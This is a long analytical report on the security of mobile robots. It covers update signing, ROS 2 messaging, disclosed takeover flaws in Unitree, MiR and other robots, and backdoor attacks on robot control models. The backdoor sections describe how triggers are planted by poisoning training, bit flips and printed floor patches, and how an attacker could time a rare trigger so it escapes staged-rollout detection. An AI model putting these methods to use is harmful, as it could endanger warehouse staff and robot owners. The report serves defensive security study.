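AHA! didn't notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to vulnerability reports. In June 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22294*, a record in another vulnerability database, still had no information about a fixed version. Unitree could repair the flaw with an update that adds a public key and a signature check. But existing robots would have to accept that update without the check, so an attacker who had already tampered with a robot might be able to block or fake the repair.

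### Who would send the forged package?

VicOne claims that CVE-2026-1442 "closes the delivery loop" because an attacker can craft a package with a backdoored model that passes the robot's checks and arrives silently through the maker's over-the-air update channel. The disclosure supports the claim that such a package can pass the checks, but both AHA! and NVD state that there was no publicly documented way to subvert the update process and insert a package without the owner's knowledge.

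Forging a package and delivering it are separate attacks. To use the maker's channel, the attacker would also have to break into the update server, redirect robots to a false server, or replace the package in transit. AHA! notes that a second flaw allowing this would make the first much more valuable, since an attacker could then update robots in the field at will. VicOne's text is written as if someone had already found that second flaw.

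Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Model Jailbreak* that the phone app for the Go2 doesn't properly check the identity of the servers it connects to, so someone positioned on the network could read and change what passes between the app and Unitree's cloud. This doesn't supply the missing step, because the flaw is in the app, and the researchers didn't show that the robot's own updater has it or that they could alter an update in transit.

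They also found that a person with access to a physical port on the Go2 can read and rewrite all its firmware, and that the robot has no secure boot to reject the altered version. That attacker doesn't need a forged update, and neither does one who uses the Bluetooth takeover described in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, which gives full control of a robot. Unitree's OTA service is therefore probably one of the harder ways to get a tampered model onto its robots.

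The robots had no signature check, so the disclosed flaw does not show that attackers can compromise signing infrastructure. VicOne cites it as proof that they can, and advises against relying on firmware signing alone.

VicOne recommends comparing the weights with known-good hashes before every update. This is still sound advice because, as with downloaded models, a valid signature doesn't show that the weights are clean. The comparison only helps if the hashes come from somewhere other than the build server, such as the team that trained and tested the model. Otherwise an attacker who replaces the model can replace its hash too.

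### Limiting what a stolen key can do

With a single signing key, one theft is enough to forge any release. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, starts from the assumption that attackers will sometimes steal keys. TUF's *Security* calls its aim "compromise resilience", meaning that users stay as safe as possible after a theft. TUF's *Roles and metadata* divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

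- The targets role signs the list of files in a release, with their hashes and sizes.
- The snapshot role signs the version numbers of those lists, so that an attacker can't combine files from different releases, such as a new model with an old motion controller.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement of which snapshot is current. The statement soon expires, so a robot can notice that someone is withholding updates.
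- The root role specifies which keys belong to each role and how many signatures each role needs. It can also replace stolen keys.

The required number of signatures is called the threshold. Uptane, a version of this approach designed for cars, suggests three of four keys for the targets role and five of eight for root. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any given key, independently of the others. The chance of stealing at least three of four is 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or about 0.05%, a hundredth of the risk with a single key. The calculation doesn't hold if all four keys are on the same machine. Uptane therefore recommends keeping the important keys offline and describes extra keys as pointless for roles that sign automatically on a server, because whoever takes over the server can use them all.

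Uptane also splits the update service in two. The Image repository holds the software, and people sign its contents with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated server that decides which vehicle gets which software and signs those decisions with online keys. A vehicle computer that performs full verification checks both repositories' signatures. An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose among releases the maker has signed, but can't add a new one.

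The attacker could still choose an old release with a known flaw. To prevent this, the maker gives each release a counter, and the vehicle rejects any release with a lower counter than the installed one. The check also makes it harder for the maker to withdraw a faulty update, since someone has to use the offline keys to approve the older version again.

Under Uptane, small controllers may perform only partial verification, which relies on the Director alone, so an attacker needs only the Director's key to deceive them. An attacker who sets back a robot's clock can also make it accept expired statements. After a serious key theft, Uptane recommends updating every vehicle by hand, since the maker can't be sure who controls a compromised computer. A warehouse operator would have to take each robot out of service to do this.

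*Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) reports that adoption of Uptane has grown since 2016. It also describes in-toto, an extension that verifies the steps of the supply chain and so addresses tampering before the final signature. Outside cars, Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys* explains how customers can use Uptane with offline keys on the company's platform for embedded computers. An AMR maker could adopt the same tools, but the robot makers' descriptions above mention only signing in general or, for Spot, a single release key for each product.

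### Fifty robots under one key and under several

VicOne's hypothetical fleet of 50 AMRs illustrates what these measures would change. In the first arrangement, one key signs every monthly release, and all 50 robots install it on the same night. In the second, each release needs signatures from three of four offline keys, an online Director controls a staged rollout, and the robots perform full verification. Two robots run the new release for a week, eight more join in the second week, and the other 40 follow. The table shows how many robots could receive a tampered model under each arrangement.

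| What the attacker controls | One key, no stages | Split keys, staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| One release key, without a way to deliver a package | 0 | 0 |
| One release key and the update servers | 50 | 0, because two signatures are missing |
| The build server, before signing | 50 | 2 in the first week, 10 in the second, then 50 |
| Enough release keys and all the online keys | 50 | 50, because the attacker can skip the stages |

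Split keys help most when the attacker has stolen one key. They don't help against a compromised build server, because three honest employees may sign a poisoned model without knowing it. In that case the fleet depends on the staged rollout, and on someone noticing a problem before the last stage.

Let p be the chance that, on a given day, one robot meets the trigger and someone notices the result. Over n robot-days, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first week has 14 robot-days, and the two weeks together have 84. If p is 1%, the chance of discovery is 13% after the first week and 57% after the second. If p is 5%, the chances are 51% and 99%.

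VicOne's trigger, a yellow floor marker common in warehouses, would therefore work against the attacker. Robots would probably see such a marker during the first stage, and some might misbehave in front of the staff watching them. A rare trigger would be safer. If someone brought it into the building only after the final stage, p would be zero until then and the staged rollout would not reveal the tampering. But the attacker would then need a person on site as well as access to the build server.

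Uptane similarly recommends trying updates on reserved vehicles before releasing them to the rest. But if the maker's Director controls this staged rollout, an attacker who controls the Director can skip the stages. Even then, operators can stage the rollout themselves if they decide when each robot installs an update, as Spot and Stretch owners can.

### Changing a model after the check

A signature check at installation can't detect changes that an attacker makes afterwards. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a finished vision-language-action (VLA) model by flipping 68 bits of its weights, without retraining. By comparison, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 112 billion bits.

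The attack uses visual features the model has already learned. Sixty of the flips make one internal unit respond strongly to the trigger, a red mug, and very little to the rest of the scene. The other eight change a single weight further along, which amplifies the response enough to disrupt the robot's actions.

Zhao and colleagues tested two models, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, on the four LIBERO suites. The attack success rate (ASR), calculated with BadVLA's formula, was between 90.22% and 100%. The models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks with the mug in view, and without it their success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The attacker has to choose which bits to flip, because 68 random flips made OpenVLA-OFT fail every task, with or without the mug. Most objects resembling the red mug didn't trigger the backdoor, although orange mugs caused some failures. Like BadVLA, the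 backdoor makes the robot fail but doesn't let the attacker choose what the robot does instead.

The safeguards that could detect a tampered model depend on where the attacker changes the bits. If the weights are altered on the robot's disk, a hash tree like Spot's would reveal the change the next time the robot read the file, provided the tree covered the model. If the weights are altered only in working memory, the file on disk still matches its signature, so checking the file would miss the change. Restarting the robot would load the clean weights again, but an AMR might run for days without a restart.

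Nobody has yet shown this attack on a physical robot. Zhao and colleagues altered the bits in software and ran the models in simulation. They cite Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them, as a way to flip bits in real hardware, but they didn't induce any such faults. Their search could pick any bit in the weights it considered, but in a real memory chip an attacker may not be able to flip all the bits the attack needs.

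The attacker also needs an exact copy of the model to find the right bits. Getting one is easy if the maker uses a public checkpoint unchanged, and much harder if the maker has fine-tuned the model and encrypts its updates. An attacker who already has administrator access to the robot could change the bits without a hardware fault, but could just as well replace the whole model.

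## What can an attacker reach through the robot's network, radio links and fleet software?

Several commercial robots have had flaws that let an outsider gain administrator access without touching the machine. The attacker had to be connected to the robot's local network, be within Bluetooth range, or have access to a server that controls many robots. Other flaws gave control of the robot's movements or cameras but not of its software, which an attacker must be able to change in order to replace a learned model.

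### How do the programs in a ROS 2 robot exchange messages?

A robot built on ROS 2 runs many small programs, called nodes. One might read the LiDAR, another estimate the robot's position and another drive the motors. They exchange data through topics, which are named channels that each carry one type of message. A node publishes a message to a topic without addressing it to a particular node, and every node subscribed to the topic receives it.

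ROS 2 connects a robot's software components through DDS, a messaging standard. Each participant announces itself and the topics it publishes and subscribes to across its domain, a numbered group on the network. Matching publishers and subscribers then exchange messages directly, without a central server that could reject new participants. This lets a developer add a sensor or swap a planner without changing the rest of the robot.

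*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that DDS, by default, lets any participant join any domain without authentication. Suppose an AMR's motor controller subscribes to a topic for velocity commands, each a pair (v, ω) of forward speed and turning rate. The navigation software normally publishes these commands, but an intruder who connects a laptop to the robot's network can publish them too, and the controller can't distinguish the intruder's commands from the real ones. The intruder could also publish false LiDAR readings, or subscribe to the camera topic and watch the video.

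None of this requires a programming error, because ROS 2 is designed to work this way when its security is off. But the attacker must first reach the network, so keeping the robots on a separate, well-protected network removes much of the danger.

### What does SROS 2 add?

SROS 2 turns on security functions that the DDS standard already defines. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, describes the three that ROS 2 uses:

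- **Identity:** Each participant has a private key and a certificate, which links the matching public key to a name. A certificate authority, usually run by the robot's developer or operator, signs the certificates, and participants check each other's before they exchange data.
- **Permissions:** A signed file lists the topics that a participant may publish or subscribe to.
- **Encryption:** Participants encrypt their messages and add a code that reveals any change in transit.

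The laptop in the example has no valid certificate, so the robot's nodes would not communicate with it. Permissions also limit the damage if an attacker takes over one of the robot's own programs. A camera driver, for instance, needs to publish images but not velocity commands.

In ROS 2, what an attacker gains by taking over one program depends on how the developer groups programs into enclaves. The programs in an enclave share one set of keys and permissions. A developer may create an enclave for each program, or one for a whole robot or even a swarm. If the camera driver and the navigation software share an enclave, an attacker who takes over the driver can steer the robot.

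According to the ROS 2 documentation, security is off by default, even when the necessary files are present. If a developer turns it on without strict enforcement, a program whose security files are missing or invalid still starts, but without protection. Fazzari notes that protected programs won't communicate with unprotected ones, so a single mistake may be noticeable because one part of the system stops communicating. But if several programs have the same mistake, they can still communicate with each other and with an attacker.

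Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think poor usability is one reason many robots remain unprotected. They cite a survey of people from the ROS community in which 73% thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% had invested anything. Their tools can observe the messages on a running robot and write a permissions file that allows them. They tried this on a TurtleBot3 with Navigation2 and SLAM Toolbox, two widely used packages for driving and mapping. The first run should be on a controlled network, because otherwise the file might also permit an intruder's messages. In 2022 the tools offered no particular help with distributing the keys securely to the robots, a substantial job for a large fleet.

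SROS 2 authenticates the sender of a message but can't verify that the data is true, so a program already running on the robot can still send false data, as Shen and colleagues' malicious package did.

### Takeovers within Bluetooth range

An attacker within Bluetooth range can take over some robots without access to their network. Many robots use Bluetooth for their first setup, when the owner's phone tells the robot which Wi-Fi network to join. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in this setup on Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots trusted anyone who had certain encryption keys, which Unitree had built into the firmware and Makris had already published. The setup software then ran the attacker's commands as root.

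IEEE Spectrum reports that the flaw is "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. The researchers' published proof of concept only restarts a robot. They contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped responding in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes what appears to be the same flaw and states that all Unitree models use firmware from a common codebase. This would explain how one mistake affected both humanoids and quadrupeds.

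A second Bluetooth takeover followed in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. An attacker on the same network as the robot can use one of them without logging in, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). The other, CVE-2026-76640, works from Bluetooth range without pairing, according to VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Bluetooth attack has a lower severity score, 7.7 against 8.7, because it is more complex.

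Part of the Bluetooth attack depended on Unitree's cloud service, which would reveal each robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). Unitree added an ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. The day after publication, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that owners could still obtain their own robots' keys and that Unitree had published no guidance confirming a fixed firmware version. On 1 September, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026).

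Laflamme also says UniBLEed can spread between robots, but tested it on only two G1s in one room. The cloud check should make it much harder for an infection to reach another owner's robots, but it helps less within one company's fleet. If the robots still have the old firmware, someone who steals the company's Unitree account could probably obtain all their keys.

An attack over Bluetooth requires the attacker, or an infected robot, to be nearby, but an attack through the cloud does not. At the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also found flaws in the robots' Bluetooth and LoRa radio links.

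So many of these cases involve Unitree partly because researchers can afford its robots, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who told IEEE Spectrum that the robots are also already in use around the world. Few independent researchers can buy a warehouse AMR and its fleet software, so a short list of known flaws in an AMR is weak evidence that it is secure.

### Control without a login

The Go2 had a flaw that came directly from open DDS. Some firmware versions between 1.1.7 and 1.1.11 don't authenticate messages on one topic, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*. An attacker on the same network can use that topic to store a program on the robot and assign it to a button on the handheld controller. The program runs as root when the operator presses the button, and the assignment survives a restart.

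NVD lists no patch from Unitree, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22178* recommends firmware newer than 1.1.11. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179*, a related flaw lets an attacker anywhere run code on any Go2 whose owner imports and runs a malicious program from the Unitree app's community marketplace.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) reported flaws in a quadruped robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, drive the robot, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an intruder join the operator's session unnoticed, and a third let an intruder disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

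The advisory concerns version 5.5.0 of the controller app. INCIBE knew of no fix at the time, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still found none in December. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already listed one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version of the system.

An attacker who can only stop a robot or cut its connection does less harm to an AMR than to a quadruped. Sabouri points out that a wheeled robot stays upright when it stops, but a legged robot must keep balancing and may fall if a command arrives late on a staircase.

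### Flaws in wheeled robots

Researchers found the same kinds of mistake in AMRs years before UniPwn. In 2020, the security firm Alias Robotics disclosed 14 flaws in MiR robots and in other makers' products built on them. It had found more than 100, and went public after months of failed attempts to work with MiR, according to its *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*. The US government agency CISA lists five robot models, from the MiR100 to the MiR1000, and the fleet software in its advisory *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*. It gives a severity score of 9.8 and warns that working exploits were public.

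One of the flaws matches the laptop example. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* explains that MiR had used default ROS packages, which exposed the robot's messages without authentication, so an attacker on the local network could take control. MiR had built more than 5,000 AMRs in total by then, for customers in over 60 countries, according to Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack*. Many of those robots may have been on networks that an outsider couldn't easily reach.

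MiR distributed software updates, and the more recent flaws require the attacker to log in first. Lockheed Martin's red team, a group that tests security by attacking systems, found two of these flaws in software before version 3.0.0. One, described in MiR's *MSA-16*, let a logged-in user run commands on the operating system of both the robots and MiR Fleet. The other, described in MiR's *MSA-13*, let a logged-in user copy files from a robot. Requiring a login is an improvement, but it does little if the customer keeps the default password, which Idaho State University advised MiR users to change.

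Aethon's TUG is an AMR that carries medicines and supplies through hospitals, opening doors and taking lifts. In April 2022, the security firm Cynerio (2022) announced five flaws in the system, named JekyllBot:5, and said that hundreds of hospitals used the robots. The most serious flaw was in the TUG Home Base Server, which controls the robots. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), an attacker could connect to the server without a login and take control of the robots. Two other flaws let an attacker add malicious code to the fleet console's web pages, and the code would run in the browser of an employee who opened them. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department, states that the flaws affected all server versions before 24 and that Aethon had put a mitigation plan in place.

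### How does one breach reach a whole fleet?

The Home Base Server shows why fleet software is an attractive target. A fleet server already has a trusted connection to every robot, and the robots are designed to follow its commands, so an attacker who controls the server doesn't have to break into any robot. SROS 2 can keep unauthorized parties off that connection, and OSRF describes how Open-RMF, open-source software for coordinating several robots, uses it for this purpose. But SROS 2 wouldn't stop false jobs from a compromised server, because they would carry the server's valid credentials.

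One robot's credentials can have a similar effect if they work on others. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a case involving Shark home vacuums, which also plan their own routes from a map. Each vacuum had its own certificate for Amazon's cloud, but the permissions were so broad that anyone with one vacuum's certificate could command others in the same cloud region. A researcher known as tokay0 confirmed this with two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours in one region, he also saw replies of the kind associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers, but he didn't try to control those machines. SharkNinja fixed the problem in its cloud in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

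The vacuums had separate identities, as they should, but the flaw was in their permissions. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Let n be the number of robots in a fleet and q the chance that someone extracts a given robot's credentials within a year, independently of the others. If each robot's credentials work only on that robot, the attacker can expect to control nq robots. If any robot's credentials work on all of them, the expected number is n(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). For 50 robots and a q of 1%, the first figure is 0.5 and the second is about 20. In the second case, the attacker has a 39% chance of controlling the whole fleet and otherwise controls none of it.

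A warehouse management system, which tracks stock and orders, usually sits above the fleet server. *Hacking warehouses by all means necessary* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by Sergey Sidorov and Haidar Kabibo on attacking this system and the devices around it, including barcode scanners, handheld terminals, wireless printers and robots. The speakers warn that an attack on the management system can halt a whole warehouse. The AMRs would then stand idle for lack of orders, even though their own software was intact. An attacker who takes over a scanner or printer on the same network as the robots may also be able to reach the robots' DDS messages.

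### How common are such flaws, and do makers fix them?

In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 robot-specific flaws (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by a user. The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255 (about 50%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

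A flaw can also stay in the database long after most owners have updated, and many flaws never lead to an attack. In a 2025 review, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici found no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids.

### Could an intruder replace the robot's model?

| Robot | Where the attacker has to be | Access gained | Fix | Could the attacker replace a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1, H1 (UniPwn) | Bluetooth range | Root | Most fixes complete, according to Unitree | Yes, in principle |
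| Unitree G1 EDU (UniBLEed) | Bluetooth range or same network | Root | Cloud check; new firmware, unchecked by Laflamme | Yes, in principle |
| Unitree Go2 (CVE-2026-27509) | Same network, and the operator must press a button | Root | Newer firmware, according to Positive Technologies | Yes, in principle |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Robot's internal Wi-Fi | Cameras, sensors, movement, stopping | None reported | No known way |
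| MiR robots (open ROS messages, 2020) | Same network | Control of the robot | Software updates | No known way |
| MiR robots and Fleet before 3.0.0 | Network, with a login | Commands on the operating system | Version 3.0.0 | Probably |
| Aethon TUG | Network connection to the server | Control of the robots | Server version 24 | No known way |

Root access normally lets an intruder overwrite any file, including a model's weights. Secure boot and a signed hash tree, which Spot has, would make this much harder. Paganini quotes Laflamme as writing that an intruder on a G1 could swap or backdoor its onboard ResNet models, a common type of image-recognition network, and could disable collision detection. Neither Paganini nor the vulnerability records report that Laflamme did any of this, and the disclosures of UniPwn and CVE-2026-27509 don't report a replaced model.

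The MiR command flaw is the most relevant to warehouses. MiR rates the flaw's possible effect on system integrity as high but doesn't say whether the commands run as root, so it is unclear whether an intruder could change a particular model file. The MiR flaw that lets a user copy files would not let an attacker replace a model, but it could provide the exact copy that FlipVLA requires if the robot stores the model in a readable place.

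Replacing a model also takes more work than taking over the robot. The attacker needs a backdoored model that accepts the same inputs, produces the same kind of outputs and runs fast enough on the robot's computer. An intruder with root access can already send movement commands, so the extra work makes sense mainly for someone who expects to lose that access. A backdoor would remain after the owner changed the passwords or fixed the original vulnerability, until an update replaced the model. With either method, if the AMR has a safety-rated scanner, the intruder would still have to deal with it.

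VicOne's argument requires a delivery route, which CVE-2026-1442 lacks. The UniPwn and UniBLEed takeovers partly supply one, because they gave attackers access to the robot without the maker's update channel. However, they worked on Unitree's legged robots, from close by and one robot at a time unless the infection spread. An attacker trying to reach 50 AMRs silently would more likely go through the fleet server, provided that the server can install software as well as assign jobs.

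## Do backdoor triggers work on a robot moving through a real building?

As an AMR drives past a trigger, the trigger's size, shape and position in the camera image change from frame to frame. The robot's model may also take in LiDAR readings, which the attacker can't control and which differ on every run.

### What movement does to a trigger

Perspective alone greatly changes how a floor marker looks to the robot's camera. If the camera has a focal length of f pixels and sits at height h above the floor, a marker of width W and length L at distance d appears about fW/d pixels wide and fhL/d² pixels tall. At twice the distance, it looks half as wide and a quarter as tall.

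Suppose a small robot has a camera 20 cm above the floor, and its model takes images 84 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. The focal length f is then about 73 pixels. A 20 cm square marker lying flat on the floor covers about 29 by 12 pixels at half a metre. At two metres it is 7 pixels wide and less than one pixel tall, so the model has almost nothing to respond to. A higher camera or a higher-resolution image extends the range.

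The marker also moves down the image as the robot approaches, and some backdoors are very sensitive to position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in image classifiers using a 3-by-3-pixel square that was always in the same place. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to below 50%. When they randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images during training, the attack worked even on images transformed in these ways. It also worked on printed pictures photographed from near and far, where the ordinary version failed.

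DropVLA has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues always drew its red circle in the top left corner of the training images. The attack succeeded in 99.5% of simulated runs with the circle there, 85.5% with it at the bottom right and 0.5% with it in the centre. Doubling the circle's size, fading it or replacing it with a triangle made no difference.

On a real Franka arm, the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials. The trigger was a blue cube that stayed still while the camera's viewpoint changed. The model and the trigger also differed from those in simulation, so the cube's position in the camera's view may not explain the whole drop in success. The attack by Zhang and colleagues rarely failed on industrial arms, but those arms worked in a fixed space under a downward-facing camera.

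An attacker can make a trigger more reliable by varying where it appears during training. *BEAT* did this for planners that control a simulated household robot from first-person images. In one of its two test environments the trigger was a knife, which activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time in bathrooms, garages and other places where it had never appeared in training. In the other, the trigger was a vase, and most of the failed attacks failed because the backdoor did not activate. One reason was that the vase was small in the image or partly hidden.

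Blur seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for large triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven objects as triggers for face recognition. Sunglasses and a bandana still worked even when blur, compression or noise had noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on images without triggers. Earrings worked poorly because the models made little use of anything off the face. A trigger at the edge of an AMR's view might fail for a similar reason.

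Light and viewing angle can change how a trigger's colours and pattern appear. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the relative position of two objects, a person and an umbrella held overhead, as its trigger. The researchers changed only the labels in 1.5% of an object detector's training images. More than 97% of attacks succeeded in phone videos shot from 1 to 17 metres away, in conditions ranging from indoor light to strong sunlight. In one version of the attack, the detector no longer reported the person. An AMR that used such a detector might still register the person with its LiDAR.

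### A printed patch on the floor

The most relevant experiment for AMRs, reported in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), used a wheeled TurtleBot3 Burger. The robot's navigation policy takes an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 distances from a 2D LiDAR, and outputs a turning rate and a forward speed of up to 0.22 metres per second. The policy is much smaller than a VLA and takes no written instructions.

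DGBA (diffusion-guided backdoor attack) was tested on a real robot in an indoor space with stationary obstacles, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor, and the attack leaves the LiDAR data untouched. The attacker chooses one of four behaviours: turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop.

Planting the backdoor takes three steps:

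- The attacker chooses 5% of the training steps, about 102 in each batch of 2,048. These are the steps with the largest advantage in absolute value, |Aₜ|, where Aₜ is the difference between the result the robot achieved and the result the policy's own estimate predicted. Such steps have the most influence on what the policy learns.
- A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images, generates a different patch for each chosen step. The attacker varies its size, brightness and contrast, sometimes covers part of it, and pastes it into the camera image.
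- The attacker trains the policy to give the wrong command on those images by lowering (v − v\*)²/v²ₘₐₓ + (w − w\*)²/w²ₘₐₓ. Here v and w are the policy's speed and turning rate, and v\* and w\* are the attacker's. For driving straight on, v\* is 90% of top speed and w\* is zero.

The experiments compared DGBA with three earlier attacks on policies trained with two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO. All the attacks had the same 5% budget and the same random variations in the patch's appearance. The clean success rate is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour after the patch came into view.

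| Attack | Clean success, PPO | ASR, PPO | Clean success, TRPO | ASR, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The 83.5% figure is stronger evidence of attacker control than BadVLA's higher scores, because merely making the robot fail its task doesn't count as a successful attack. In one demonstration, the robot drove straight into an obstacle. The LiDAR readings were correct, but they went into the same corrupted network as the camera image, so they did not protect the robot.

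The attacker needs more access than the paper's threat model suggests. The threat model only lets the attacker add visual triggers to a small part of the training data, but the published algorithm also calculates advantages during training, adds a separate update with its own loss, and trains the patch generator together with the policy, which someone who only supplied data couldn't do.

The results tables omit the number of trials, so small differences may be due to chance. They also don't break down the ASR by behaviour, and stopping may be much easier to cause than a controlled turn. The robot moved at only 0.22 metres per second, a speed at which a camera taking 22 images per second records about 100 images per metre. On an AMR moving at 1.5 metres per second, the same camera would record about 15, and the trigger would have much less time to work.

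### Why does a single fixed patch do worse?

When Huang and colleagues replaced the generated patches with one fixed patch, the attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. They attribute the drop to the policy responding to the image and the LiDAR readings together. During training, a fixed patch appears with a limited set of readings, and the policy may learn to respond to that combination, so the patch works less well in a real room, where the readings are different.

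Training on many different patches makes the policy learn what they have in common, so its response depends less on the details of any one training run. The attacker needs this variety only in training and still prints just one patch for the real robot.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it. It states that training on many patches makes the attacker's loss vary less as the LiDAR readings change, but varying the patch doesn't guarantee this. The generator adds variety, but its training also favours patches that make the policy act as the attacker wants. Some of the gain may come from this optimisation, as it did in the attack that needed only 1% poisoned data. The paper also doesn't report how the untampered policy reacts to the printed patch, so the patch may be working partly as an adversarial patch, which needs no backdoor.

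Other changes also had a large effect on the ASR. It was 56.7% without the random variations in size, light and angle, and 51.6% when the attacker chose training steps at random. Poisoning 15% of the steps raised the ASR to 89.4% but lowered clean success to 81.6%, a drop that a buyer might notice.

The published settings put the training patch at a fixed position near the bottom centre of the image. A robot that drives straight towards a patch on the floor will at some point bring it into that area. If the patch lies to one side of the route, it may never appear there, and the attack might fail as DropVLA did.

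### A trigger under the robot's feet

A trigger doesn't have to be visible to a camera. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the forces on the feet of a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes that produces different forces from a flat floor when the robot walks across it. A vision-language model plans the route using a summary of these forces, a map and a list of nearby objects. After the trigger, the backdoored model chooses a destination near a blue cylinder that stands for a person.

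A robot's feet also register unusual forces when it starts, stops or bumps into a wall, so the training data paired 800 of these false alarms with normal behaviour and 124 real crossings with the attacker's response. In a test on recorded inputs, the planner chose the attacker's destination in 61 of 80 real crossings. It behaved normally in 74 of 80 false alarms and 79 of 80 ordinary cases.

This is much weaker evidence than the TurtleBot3 experiment because it comes from scoring the planner's written output. The simulated robot sometimes headed for the cylinder, but its route didn't always cross the patch, and the researchers gave no success rate for complete runs. They also repeated each of the 124 crossings six times in training, so crossings made up about 30% of the examples. An attacker who could add only a few recordings might get a weaker result.

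A wheeled AMR could in principle have a similar backdoor if its model used wheel slip or vibration as an input. Checking camera images and written instructions would not reveal such a trigger.

### What happens when a robot passes the trigger repeatedly?

An AMR may use the same aisle many times a day, so an attacker doesn't need the trigger to work every time. If each pass activates the backdoor with probability 83.5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one activation in three passes is

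1 − (1 − 0.835)³ = 0.996, or 99.6%.

Repetition helps weak attacks even more. DropVLA succeeded in 20% of attempts on the real arm, and the same formula gives a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts and 89% in ten.

But passes by the same robot are not independent. The robot approaches the same patch from the same direction, often in the same light, so whatever made the first pass fail will probably still be there on the next. Suppose the attack works on 95% of passes in four buildings out of five and on 37.5% in the fifth. The average is still 83.5%, but the chance of at least one activation in three passes is 95.1%. In the extreme case, the patch always works in 83.5% of buildings and never in the rest, so the chance of activation stays at 83.5% however many passes the robot makes.

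The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' argument that a robot crossing the stones gives the planner's backdoor several chances to activate. Consecutive readings from one crossing are likely to be similar. Repetition also increases false activations. At the 7.5% rate in their test, ten independent bumps and stumbles would have a 54% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once.

Activating a backdoor usually won't hurt anyone. If a person is in the robot's path on one pass in 50, about 49 out of 50 activations will happen when nobody is there. The robot will make an odd turn or hit a shelf, and staff may take it out of service before it harms anyone. An attacker who wants to injure someone therefore needs to control when the trigger appears.

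### A common trigger or a rare one?

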